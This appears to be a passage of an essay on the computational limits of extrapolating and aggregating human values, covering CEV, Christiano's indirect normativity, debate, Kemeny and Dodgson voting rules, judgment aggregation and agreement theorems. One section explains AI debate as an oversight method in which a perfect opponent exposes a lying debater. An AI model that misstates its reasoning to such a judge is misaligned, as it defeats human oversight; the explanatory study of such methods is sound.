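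Asking which order Nora would want us to use may not settle the question, because each extrapolated Nora may endorse the order that produced her, and the actual Nora has probably never thought about it. Carlsmith suggests that at some point a person may have to decide which extrapolation to be guided by, because there is no further fact for her to discover. Twelve arguments can be arranged in about 479 million orders. Computing power can reveal two that lead to different verdicts, which would prove that the order matters, but it can't show which order is right.

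Yudkowsky expected something similar. He thought different starting definitions might lead to different self-consistent end points, which would be acceptable if each were a good place to live. This is reasonable for an engineer trying to avoid a disaster, but harder to accept in a theory on which extrapolation determines what is right, since the theory would then give several incompatible answers.

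Arbital recommends that the AI leave alone the questions on which people's extrapolated volitions disagree. Extrapolated people might all want to stay alive but differ about pizza toppings, so the AI should protect their lives and let them order their own pizza. If someone's preferences among three toppings form a cycle, as Nora's did among three kinds of help, the AI could ask her to choose from all three at once, estimate which she would enjoy most, or let her pick for herself. It could also work out what she would ask for if she understood the cycle, and fall back on one of the other methods if her answer depended on how someone explained it. These methods are all sensible, but they can lead to different toppings.

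### Definitions exact enough for a program

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out to define a goal of this kind precisely. *Indirect normativity* is Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would discover it, without listing what is valuable. Christiano's definition starts with a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, found by searching possible models for one that explains detailed brain-imaging data. The modelled person can use an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory for as long as she likes, and could simulate colleagues or whole societies to help her think. She then produces a number, U, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the proposal, warns against running an AI with this goal, but adds that "at least it is pinned down precisely".

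Evaluating U directly would mean simulating the person and everything she decided to run. This may be uncomputable, because U might have no value if she accidentally started a program that never halts, and no program can check for every such accident in advance. Stopping any calculation that took more than a million years would catch most mistakes, but Christiano wants her to be able to run calculations of any finite length. A commenter suggested giving the imaginary computer an instruction that determines whether a program will halt. This would prevent the accidents, but no real computer could carry out that instruction. A fixed limit on the whole process makes U computable, but evaluating it would still take an absurd amount of computation.

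Her final views might also not deserve any authority. She might put off the task forever in a world where she could have anything she wanted. Christiano accepts that realizing she was hypothetical might change her views about how much hypothetical people matter. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a version that relies on people much more like us. Each person can pass the question to someone in a slightly later possible future, who has had more time to think. An AI would then have to predict people living fairly ordinary lives, which is easier than predicting someone with an infinite computer. But a later person who regretted how her world came about might keep quiet if admitting her regret would lead the AI to choose a future without her.

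Christiano has also proposed a method in which a person consults copies of herself. Nora spends a day on a question and can ask copies of herself smaller questions, and each copy can do the same. Without a limit on the number of levels, the process might never end. If Nora and her copies each ask ten questions and there are ten levels below her, the bottom level alone contains ten billion copies, who work for a day each, or 27 million years in total. A program needs to store only Nora and one copy from each level at a time, eleven in all, because it can finish one branch before starting the next. With a polynomial number of levels and a polynomial amount of work for each copy, the method can answer exactly the questions in PSPACE, if the copies follow instructions without mistakes.

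Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proved a similar result about debate in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which is right. A judge with polynomial time can answer only questions in P on her own. If a perfectly capable adviser can show her one piece of evidence, she can also check "yes" answers to questions in NP. If two debaters play perfectly and take a polynomial number of turns, she can judge any question in PSPACE.

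This works because the debaters can narrow a huge dispute until it is small enough for the judge to check. Suppose one debater says that Nora would favour lending after fifty years of simulated reflection, at a thousand steps a second. That is about 1.6 trillion steps, too many for a judge to follow. So the debater has to describe Nora's exact state of mind at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 41 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. If the debater lied about the result, there must be an error in at least one step, and a perfect opponent will always choose a half that contains one.

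The judge in this example has to recognize a correct step in a model of Nora's mind, while the honest debater has to know what state Nora would be in at each point. Debate therefore lets the judge check steps with little computation, but the debaters still have to do the hard calculation, and perhaps the whole simulation.

June Ku's formal metaethics, first published in 2019, is written as a program for an infinitely fast computer. It starts with complete causal models of the world and of the adult human brains in it. For each brain, it searches for the simplest set of beliefs and preferences that explains how the brain would respond to every possible input, favouring explanations on which the person is coherent and pursues her goals sensibly. It then weights the ways the person might develop by how well each meets her own standards for making decisions.

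According to Ku, every part of this program is computable except for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. If a program could calculate that length, a slightly longer one could search for a string that no program under a million bits can produce, and then print it. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, a contradiction. Ku suggests replacing the exact length with a finite approximation. The computation required would still grow faster than exponentially. A brain that received just 1,000 bits of input would have about 10^301 possible inputs.

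Using an approximation may also change the result, since it could favour a different account of what Nora wants from the exact measure when two accounts are about equally simple. This matters because, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, simplicity alone doesn't separate a person's desires from her mistakes. Ku has to separate them with requirements about coherence and sensible choice, which are assumptions about what people are like.

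### Acting on a quantity nobody can calculate

The usual reply is that nobody needs to calculate the exact result. The comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article compares extrapolation to chess. A programmer can't do much with the advice that a good move is "wise", but can use a definition of winning positions and the search that leads to them to specify what a computer should look for. No computer can search the whole game, but programmers can approximate the exact definition, and chess programs play extremely well.

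Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the same idea in terms of expected value. An outcome's value is how good a person would judge it to be after ideal reflection, and the AI picks the action with the highest expected value. For example, suppose a reflective Nora would rate not lending the money at 50 out of 100, and there is a 60% chance that she would rate lending it at 80 and a 40% chance that she would rate lending it at 20. Lending has an expected rating of 56, so the AI should recommend it. If one more conversation would reveal her rating for lending, the AI could then recommend the option she would rate higher, which would raise the expected rating to 68. The AI can calculate these expected ratings without carrying out her reflection.

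Christiano similarly claims that an AI could have well-founded beliefs about U without being able to evaluate it, just as we can already tell that torturing people would score badly. A commenter objects that we know this because we know about people, and the definition itself might not contain that information in a recognizable form. Suppose the definition contained only a *cryptographic hash* of the brain data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and began with a search for the data that matched it. The value of U would be the same, but an AI reasoning from the definition alone would not know that it concerned a human being.

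Christiano's answer to the general worry is that the AI could use what people know about one another, by studying how we predict each other or by asking us. This seems right, but it makes the estimates depend on evidence from outside the definition. Someone has to supply that evidence, and the AI has to recognize that it is relevant.

### Correcting the estimates

Programmers can check a chess program's estimates against the results of its games, against deeper searches and, in endgames with very few pieces, against exact answers. An estimate of someone's extrapolated volition can't be checked against anything like the result of a game, because nobody ever meets the person she would have become.

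A short-distance extrapolation has a nearly exact answer. If an AI predicts that Fred would want box B once he knew where the diamond was, someone can open the boxes and ask him. Yudkowsky says that people who want to help a friend should normally extrapolate no further than this, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

Language models can already make some predictions of this kind. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a model answer a standard social survey as each person would. The model matched their answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later, but it was predicting views they already held. Another 2024 study, by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, is closer to extrapolation because it concerned how people react to messages and other material. GPT-4's predictions of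 476 effects from 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. But these were average effects on groups, and correlation doesn't test whether predictions are the right size, since doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

A direct test would ask people for their views, let them deliberate for a weekend, and check whether a model that had seen only their first answers could predict their second. The score should measure how well the model predicts who will change their mind and in which direction, because overall accuracy would be misleading. If 75% of the answers stayed the same, a program that copied the first set would be right 75% of the time without predicting any effect of deliberation.

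Even good results over a weekend would be weak evidence of accuracy over fifty years. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of predicting each year of Nora's development correctly, and never recovers from an error. Its chance of being right about all fifty years is less than 8%. If reflection tends to bring people back to the same conclusions from slightly different starting points, the errors will fade and the model may do much better. So whether short-term accuracy is evidence of long-term accuracy depends on whether reflection converges, which the short tests can't establish.

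Yudkowsky considers a further check, a *Last Judge* who looks at the predicted outcome and says only yes or no. But a good outcome might also look terrible to her. Someone from 1800 would find much of the modern world shocking, including some of its moral progress. If the Last Judge is horrified, the extrapolation may have gone wrong, or it may have reached a conclusion that she would accept after more thought. She could reliably catch an outcome in which everyone dies, but she would be much less reliable at catching subtler mistakes.

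Longer simulations can correct shorter ones, as deeper searches do in chess, but only if the model of the person is sound. If a program models the effects of grief wrongly, it will probably make the same mistake in every run. The same problem limits Yudkowsky's hope that a whole population might be easier to predict than one person. If each of 10,000 people has an 80% chance of agreeing with something, independently of the others, the share who agree will almost certainly be between 78% and 82%. But a mistake about how people reflect would skew the predictions for everyone in the same direction, so adding more people wouldn't cancel it.

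### The people inside the simulation

A detailed enough simulation of Nora might be a person, a possibility raised by Yudkowsky and by Muehlhauser and Williamson. To estimate the spread in her wishes, a program might run her reflection 1,000 times with different random events. If the true share of runs in which she favours lending is 80%, the estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point. But if each run covered fifty years, the program would simulate 50,000 years of life. If simulated people can suffer, some of those years might be terrible, and switching off the program at the end might be killing.

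One solution is to predict Nora without simulating her in detail, as people often do when they guess what a friend will say. Complexity theory gives no guarantee that this will always work. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some tasks can be completed in a given number of steps, but no program can complete them in far fewer. For some programs, then, no general method can predict the results much faster than running them. Human reflection may have shortcuts that those programs lack, but nobody has shown that it has enough to make detailed simulation unnecessary.

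Yudkowsky accepts that ruling out conscious simulations may limit how accurately an AI can predict individuals, and could also bias its predictions. This risk is especially high when the AI predicts what people would think, after reflection, about what counts as a conscious simulation. The AI would need an answer to that question before it knew which simulations it was allowed to run, but it might need to run some of them to make the prediction.

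## Combining many people's preferences and judgments

One person's reflection can lead to several different conclusions, so there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same one. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI leaves alone questions on which people would still disagree after extrapolation, but a group sometimes has to act anyway. Suppose Nora's brother will accept only one kind of help, and nine relatives have to choose it together. Each knows all the facts and has consistent preferences. The options are again to lend him money (A), help with his job applications (B) or give him a spare room (C). Four relatives rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B.

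Six of the nine relatives prefer A to B, and seven prefer B to C, but five prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a circle, although no relative's own preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. There is no *Condorcet winner* here, meaning an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer rule avoids every such difficulty. His theorem covers rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group. It shows that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

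- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- There is no dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

Arrow's theorem shows that some conditions can't be met together, however much computing power is available, whereas a complexity result shows that a particular rule takes a lot of computation to apply. The rule "copy the oldest relative's ranking" needs almost no computation, but it makes the oldest relative a dictator.

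Idealization could get around the theorem by making people's rankings more alike. If everyone could place the options along the same line, and preferred options closer to their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people would never produce a cycle. The nine relatives have no such line, because each of the three options is somebody's last choice. Idealization could also get around the theorem by using more than rankings. If an ideal adviser could measure how strongly each relative feels, a rule could add up those strengths. But that requires a common scale, and even the copies of Nora who rated different lives didn't share one.

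### Three ways to repair a cycle

John Kemeny proposed in 1959 that a group should adopt the ranking that disagrees least with its members' rankings. Each member adds one disagreement to a ranking for every pair of options they order the other way. With three options, there are six rankings to compare.

| Ranking | A and B | B and C | A and C | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
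| B, C, A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

The best ranking is A, B, C, so the relatives should lend the money. This ranking overrules the smallest of the three majorities, the five people who prefer C to A.

Kemeny's rule breaks Arrow's second condition. If every relative moved B to the bottom of their ranking without changing the order of A and C, five would rank the options C, A, B and four would rank them A, C, B, so Kemeny's rule would put C first. The group's ranking of money and the spare room would have changed only because its members had changed their minds about job applications.

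Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed another rule in 1876, which picks the option closest to being a Condorcet winner. In *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe define an option's score as the smallest number of swaps that would make it a Condorcet winner, where each swap exchanges two neighbouring options in one person's ranking. A needs only one swap, because it would beat C if one of the relatives who rank the options B, C, A moved A up a place. B needs two swaps and C needs three, so A wins again.

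Peyton Young's 1977 rule removes people instead of changing their rankings. The winner is the option that becomes a Condorcet winner after the fewest removals. A needs two removals, B needs four and C needs six. A wins under all three rules here, but the rules can produce different winners in larger elections.

Counting disagreements is easy, but m options can be ranked in m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 ways, which is about 3.6 million for ten options, 1.3 trillion for 15 and 2.4 × 10^18 for 20. At a billion rankings a second, checking them all would take about 22 minutes for 15 options and 77 years for 20.

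### Why the winner is hard to find

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proved in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* that determining whether a given candidate has won under Dodgson's rule is NP-hard. Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* concludes that a winner's term might expire before anyone could work out who had won.

They also proved that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard. In a diagram of points connected by arrows, it is NP-hard to find the fewest arrows to delete so that no route along the remaining arrows leads back to its start. The proof turns this problem into an election by making each point an option and adding two voters for each arrow. For an arrow from x to y, the first voter ranks x first and y second, then the other options in some order. The second voter ranks those other options in the opposite order, then x, then y. The two voters agree that x is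 better than y and cancel out on every other pair. Each arrow that a ranking reverses therefore adds two disagreements, while everything else adds the same amount to every ranking. The ranking that Kemeny's rule picks reverses the fewest arrows, and those are the arrows to delete.

That construction needs many voters, but Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that four are enough. They turn each arrow into an extra option, so that an arrow from x to y becomes two claims, that x is above the arrow and that the arrow is above y. Two of the voters agree on every claim of the first type and rank every other pair in opposite orders, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. The remaining two do the same for the second type, so four voters can represent any diagram, however large. With two voters the problem is easy, since either voter's own ranking has the fewest disagreements. The problem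 can therefore be hard even for four perfectly informed people, if they have enough options.

Finding the winner also seems to be harder than the problems in NP. Counting a proposed ranking's disagreements is quick, but showing that the ranking is the best means ruling out all the others. The binary search that worked for the toy rule also works here, so the problem is in Theta-2. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that it is complete for that class.

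Hemaspaandra and colleagues had already proved the same for Dodgson's rule. Their proof uses a list of NP questions in which all the "yes" answers come before all the "no" answers. To prove that the rule is Theta-2-hard, it is enough to show that a program could use it to tell whether the number of yeses is odd. They turn each question into an election in which a certain candidate needs one swap fewer if the answer is "yes". They then combine the elections for the odd-numbered questions into one large election whose score is the sum of the separate scores, and do the same for the even-numbered questions. If the first seven of ten answers are "yes", the odd-numbered questions have four yeses and the even-numbered ones have three, but if the first eight are "yes", each group has four. Comparing the two scores, after allowing for their fixed parts, therefore shows whether the number of yeses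 is odd.

*Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* (Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel, 2001) proved that finding the winner under Young's rule is also complete for Theta-2. The proof translates another problem into this one: deciding which of two collections of sets contains the larger group of sets that don't overlap with one another. According to *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity* (2017), these voting rules matter to complexity theorists because few natural complete problems for Theta-2 were known before. Dodgson proposed his rule almost a century before complexity theory existed, so he didn't design it to be hard to compute.

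Bartholdi and colleagues also suggest "impracticality theorems", according to which any fair voting rule must sometimes require excessive computation. A 1978 theorem by Young and Arthur Levenglick shows how this can happen. They proved that only Kemeny's rule treats all options alike, never ranks Y immediately above X when a majority prefers X to Y, and, when two separate groups choose the same ranking, gives the combined group that ranking too. These conditions are compatible, unlike Arrow's, but anyone who insists on all of them has to accept an NP-hard rule. The alternative is to drop one of the conditions, as most voting rules do.

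### Easier rules and easier elections

Most familiar voting rules are easy to compute. The *Borda* rule gives an option one point each time someone ranks it above another option. Among the nine relatives, A and B tie with ten points each, and C gets seven. The *Copeland* rule counts how many other options an option beats by a majority. Here each option beats one other, so all three tie. The three hard rules all choose A.

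Borda can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner. If three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then a majority ranks A first, so A beats both rivals by three votes to two. But B wins under Borda, by seven points to six.

A small change to Dodgson's rule makes it easy to compute. Dodgson's scores contain a rounding effect, because an option that has tied with another still needs one more swap to beat it. Peter Fishburn's version replaces each person with q identical copies, divides the number of swaps by q, and takes the limit as q grows. With 100 copies of each relative, A has 400 of the 900 votes against C and needs 451, so its score is 51/100. As the number of copies grows, the scores of A, B and C approach 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Rothe and colleagues show that linear programming can find these limits in polynomial time. Fishburn's version can choose a different winner from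 Dodgson's, but little seems to be lost by removing the rounding effect, since it made the result depend on how many identical copies of each person voted.

The original rules are manageable when there are few options. The method that found Nora's best ranking by building up from smaller subsets also works for Kemeny's rule, and with 30 options it considers about a billion subsets. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* notes that Dodgson's rule is easy to compute with few options or few voters. Kemeny's rule is hard to compute even with four voters.

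Kemeny's ranking is also easier to compute when people's rankings are similar. Nadja Betzler and colleagues showed in 2009 that each option's place in Kemeny's ranking is close to its average place in the individual rankings, so a program needs to consider only a few options for each place. If two people disagree on d pairs of options on average, the number of steps grows roughly as 16^d times a polynomial. Reflection would therefore make the computation easier if it brought people's rankings closer together. But if people still disagreed on ten pairs on average, 16^d would be about a trillion.

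Another useful measure is how much the group's majorities conflict. Any ranking overrules at least the smaller side on each pair of options, which for the nine relatives means at least 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 disagreements. The best ranking has ten, an excess of one. Henning Fernau and colleagues found in 2010 that when the number of voters is odd, the best ranking can be computed in time that grows only subexponentially with this excess. For an even number of voters, they showed that no such algorithm exists if the exponential time hypothesis is true. That hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so their result no longer rules out such an algorithm.

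A program can also look for a ranking that is nearly the best. In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found a polynomial-time method for getting within any fixed margin of the best ranking. If the best ranking has 10,000 disagreements and the margin is 1%, the method finds one with at most 10,100. The running time rises very steeply as the margin shrinks. A nearly optimal ranking may also have a different winner or lack the properties that made Kemeny's rule attractive.

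Exact answers are often possible for problems of realistic size. In 1984, Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt solved an equivalent problem from economics, ordering industries so that as much trade as possible flows from earlier ones to later ones. Their program found the best order for every table they could obtain, including some with 60 industries, which have about 8 × 10^81 possible orders. A program can also split a large election into smaller ones when every option in one group beats every option outside it by a majority. Kemeny's rule then puts the whole group first, so the program can rank the two parts separately. If a hundred options split into ten groups of ten, the program has to consider only about 10,000 subsets in total.

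For Dodgson's rule, it is hard to tell whether a particular swap belongs to the shortest series of swaps. *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners* analyses a greedy method that usually succeeds when voters greatly outnumber candidates. The method never declares the wrong winner, and it reports when its answer is uncertain. The guarantee of frequent success assumes that people's rankings are random and independent, which idealized rankings presumably wouldn't be.

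All these methods start from a list of options. If the relatives had to settle 20 connected yes-or-no questions, there would be about a million combinations of answers, and nobody could rank them all, even for the Borda rule. The obvious alternative is to vote on each question separately.

### When the questions are connected

Voting question by question can make a group inconsistent even if all its members are consistent. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) gives the standard example, in which three judges must find a defendant guilty if there was a binding contract and the defendant broke it.

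| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

This is the *discursive dilemma*, and it can also arise with Nora's judgments. Her four judgments about the loan were inconsistent, but any three of them were consistent. Suppose each of four relatives rejects a different judgment and accepts the other three. Each relative is consistent, but every judgment wins by three votes to one, so the group accepts all four and is as inconsistent as Nora was at the start.

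The *premise-based procedure* takes votes only on the basic questions and derives the rest, which here yields a conviction. It runs in polynomial time if people vote on all the basic questions and those questions are independent. But it can reject a conclusion that everyone accepts. Suppose three relatives all think there is a good reason to lend Nora's brother money, but each accepts a different reason and rejects the other two. Each reason loses by two votes to one, so the result is that there is no good reason. Idealized people might well agree on what to do for different reasons, and we would presumably want a procedure for extrapolated volition to preserve that agreement.

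The *distance-based procedure* extends Kemeny's idea to judgments. It selects the consistent set of answers with the fewest disagreements, where each person who answers a question differently adds one disagreement. In the judges' case, each judge's answers have four disagreements in total, while answering "no" to everything has five. The three judges' sets of answers therefore tie, with one leading to conviction and two to acquittal.

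*The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the procedure is more decisive. Eleven technicians know that a machine has failed because component 1 is faulty, or component 3 is, or both 2 and 4 are. Three blame only component 1, three blame only 3, four blame 2 and 4, and one blames 3 and 4. For each component, a majority thinks it works, so voting on the components separately implies that nothing is wrong. Blaming only component 3 produces 19 disagreements with the technicians' judgments, blaming 2 and 4 produces 20, and blaming only component 1 produces 21. The procedure therefore blames component 3, although more technicians blamed 2 and 4 than gave any other answer.

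Endriss, Grandi and Porello prove that the distance-based procedure is complete for Theta-2, by translating Kemeny's rule into it. In the translation, each question is whether one option is above another, and the list also includes statements that rule out cycles. They include so many copies of these statements that breaking one would always add more disagreement than it could remove. Endriss, de Haan and colleagues classify eleven rules that always give consistent answers and work for any set of questions. Six are complete for Theta-2, and the other five belong to classes that are probably harder, two of them above the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

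As with elections, real cases may be easier. Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2024), in *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, use modern satisfiability solvers to compute exact answers for much larger cases than earlier programs handled.

### Checking whether majority voting is safe

A group could avoid the hard rules if it knew in advance that majority voting would never produce an inconsistency. A list of questions is *safe* for majority voting if the majority's answers are consistent whenever each person's answers are.

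With an odd number of voters, the list is safe if and only if every inconsistent set of answers contains an inconsistent set of at most two. This condition is sufficient because any two majorities share at least one person, so two incompatible claims could both win only if someone inconsistently accepted both. The judges' questions fail the test because "there was a contract", "the defendant broke it" and "not guilty" are inconsistent together but not in pairs.

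The questions Nora's relatives vote on are safe if they all accept her three general judgments and vote only on whether she should lend the money, keep the secret and tell her husband. Each general judgment rules out only a combination of two answers, so any inconsistent set of answers contains one or two that are already inconsistent. If the relatives also vote on the general judgments, the questions are no longer safe.

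Applying the test can be harder than computing the result of one vote. The test is whether every inconsistent set of answers has an inconsistent subset of at most two answers. Endriss, Grandi and Porello prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. But a group would have to run the test only once for each list of questions, and for 15 questions a program could check every set of answers.

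### Merging beliefs

*Belief merging*, a related approach that developed from belief revision, combines several people's beliefs into one consistent set without a fixed list of questions to vote on. A typical method measures how far each row of the truth table is from each person's beliefs, combines those distances into one number per row, and keeps the rows with the lowest number.

How to combine people's judgments is a moral choice. Suppose two relatives answer "yes" to three questions and a third answers "no" to all of them. Minimizing the total number of disagreements favours "yes" to everything, which produces three disagreements, all with the third relative. Minimizing the largest number of disagreements with any one person instead favours the six combinations that mix "yes" and "no", in which nobody disagrees with more than two answers. The first method follows the majority, while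 the second keeps the third relative from losing on every question. Neither is more rational, so idealizing the three relatives wouldn't determine which to use.

Sébastien Konieczny, Jérôme Lang and Pierre Marquis analysed a large family of methods for merging people's beliefs in 2004. These methods combine distances first across each person's separate beliefs and then across people, so they can use an inconsistent person's beliefs without idealizing that person first. Under mild assumptions, a polynomial-time algorithm with access to an NP solver can decide whether the merged beliefs imply a given claim. Merging is therefore no harder than many of the rules for combining judgments, and easier than the forms of belief revision at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

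### Reaching agreement by talking

Voting and merging take people's views as fixed, but idealized people could also change their views by talking to each other. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities and update them by the laws of probability can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on, their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

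Aumann's theorem gives no limit on how long two people might have to talk before they agree. Aaronson proved one in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). If they take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.1 and a 90% chance of success, that is about 1,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. The number doesn't depend on how much either person knows.

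The proof uses the average square of their estimates, which can't exceed 1. As long as the probability that they disagree by more than ε is above δ, the listener learns something new from each message, which raises this average by about δε². This can continue for at most about 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson extends the result to larger groups, where the number of messages grows polynomially with the size of the group.

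Computing the messages takes much more computation. A perfect reasoner has to keep track of every possible state of the world, and 10,000 yes-or-no facts allow 2^10,000 states. Aaronson gives a method that uses random samples to imitate the conversation so closely that nobody could tell it from one between perfect reasoners. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of facts, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion for the margins above. Aaronson accepts that the method is impractical.

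People can also agree too early. Suppose Nora sees one coin and her husband sees another, and they are estimating the probability that both landed the same way up. Each says 50%, so they agree at once and stop talking, although together they know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it as an open question under what conditions the agreed estimate is close to correct. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that when people instead tell each other which action seems best, they may exchange arbitrarily many bits on problems that a short, well-designed conversation would solve.

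Aaronson's bound assumes that people start with the same probabilities. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops that assumption and considers N agents, human or artificial, who must agree within ε on M objectives. In some cases, any method needs at least a constant times M × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", however much computing power the agents have.

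That conclusion is stronger than the bound supports, because the bound is polynomial in both the number of agents and the number of objectives. With a constant of 1 and a margin of 0.01, 100 people could agree on 1,000 objectives by exchanging about 8 megabytes. For eight billion people and one objective, the figure is about 53 billion gigabytes, which is enormous, but the growth is still polynomial. The communication required grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own. The factor N² also depends on how we count. The full proof in Nayebi (2025) adds up the communication between every pair of agents, but a single announcement to the whole group could serve many pairs at once.

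Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, using on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states for each objective. The first term is the number of messages needed to reach shared starting probabilities. This term makes the method impractical for questions with many facts, since each extra yes-or-no fact doubles D. Nayebi proves that a factor of D is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that first build shared probabilities this way.

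Aaronson and Nayebi both assume that people report their estimates honestly and are estimating the same thing. Nora's relatives could use such a conversation to agree on how likely her brother is to repay a loan. But if they rank the options differently because some care more about his independence and others about his comfort, they have no common quantity to estimate, and they could still be split four, three and two after agreeing on every probability.

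## Near-optimal scores and different verdicts

When the best-scoring solution is too hard to find, we can settle for one that scores nearly as well. But the guarantees for approximation methods, such as the 0.878 guarantee for coherence, usually cover only the total score, and Nora wants to know whether to keep her promise to her grandmother.

Suppose a problem consists of n questions. A method is a score approximation with ratio r if its solution always scores at least r times the best possible score. It is a verdict approximation with error k if its solution always differs from at least one optimal solution on at most k of the n questions. *Approximating Solution Structure* (van Rooij, Hamilton and colleagues, 2007) sets out a general framework for verdict approximation, which it calls structure approximation, and shows that neither kind of approximation guarantees the other.

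### Close in score, far apart in content

Nora's views about promises show this on a small scale. She has accepted E, so four verdicts remain open.

| Accepted along with E | Score | Share of the best score | Open verdicts that match the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and b | 19 | 100% | 4 |
| W, a and b | 17 | 89% | 3 |
| P and a | 17 | 89% | 0 |
| W only | 6 | 32% | 3 |

The two divisions that score 17 are equally good by the method's only measure, but one differs from the best division only about the deathbed promise, while the other reverses all four verdicts. The guarantee for coherence allows either, since 0.878 of the best score, 19, is about 16.7. The division in the last row gets three of the four verdicts right but has a very low score.

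A near-optimal ranking can also change the verdict for the nine relatives. The best ranking, A, B, C, agrees with 17 of their 27 pairwise preferences. The ranking B, C, A agrees with 15, or 88% as many, but puts A last instead of first.

These percentages depend on how we score a division. Accepting P and a satisfies 89% as much constraint weight as the best division does, but it violates 67% more (5 points instead of 3). If we added 1,000 points to every division's score, the same division would still be best, but accepting P and a would reach 99.8% of its score. So a high ratio means little until we know why the zero point was set where it is.

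For some purposes, a different solution with nearly the same score is just as good. Nizamee (2014), in *The intrinsic hardness of structure approximation*, describes a packing problem in which every item comes in two versions of equal weight, one worth slightly more than the other. A standard approximation method may choose only the less valuable versions. Its selection then has nothing in common with the best one but is worth almost as much, which is good enough for someone who cares only about total value. Sheldon and Young (2013), in *Hamming Approximation of NP Witnesses*, describe a problem where the content matters. Their example is reconstructing the inside of an object from x-ray images taken at many angles. A reconstruction that would produce almost the same images can have a very different interior. The content also matters to someone who wants to know what she ought to do, because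 the score is only a way of picking out the answers.

### Why verdicts are hard to approximate

Getting half the verdicts right can be trivial. If a coherence network has no privileged elements, swapping the accepted and rejected elements in a best division gives another best division. Any division, even one that rejects everything, therefore agrees with one of the two on at least half the verdicts. Nizamee, following van Rooij and colleagues, calls this approximation "by dumb luck".

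Doing much better is as hard as finding an exact solution. Suppose a fast method never got more than ten verdicts wrong, however large the network. Nora could combine 11 unconnected copies of her network into one large network and run the method on it. Ten errors can't affect all 11 copies, so the method would divide at least one copy perfectly, and she could find a perfect one by choosing the copy with the highest score. She could therefore maximize coherence quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

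Allowing more errors in larger networks doesn't necessarily help. If the method could make up to √N errors in N verdicts, Nora could use 101 copies of a network with 100 elements. The combined network would have 10,100 elements and the method could make at most 100 errors, so at least one copy would still have no errors. Nizamee reports a general version of this argument, which Iris van Rooij and Todd Wareham published in 2012. Blokpoel and van Rooij explain that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can therefore keep the number of wrong verdicts in coherence problems below a fixed limit.

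The argument doesn't rule out a method that gets 90% of the verdicts right, because the method's errors could be spread over all the copies. Sheldon and Young deal with such methods by copying a single question instead of the whole problem. Suppose Nora has a consistent list of three-way judgments about 100 questions and wants a set of answers that satisfies them all. She picks one question and adds 10,000 new ones, with judgments that force each to have the same answer as the original. A method that gets at least 51% of the 10,100 answers right makes at most 4,949 errors, so it must be right about most of the 10,001 versions of her question. She can keep the majority answer and repeat the process for the next question. If the method were fast, she could therefore use it to solve 3-SAT quickly.

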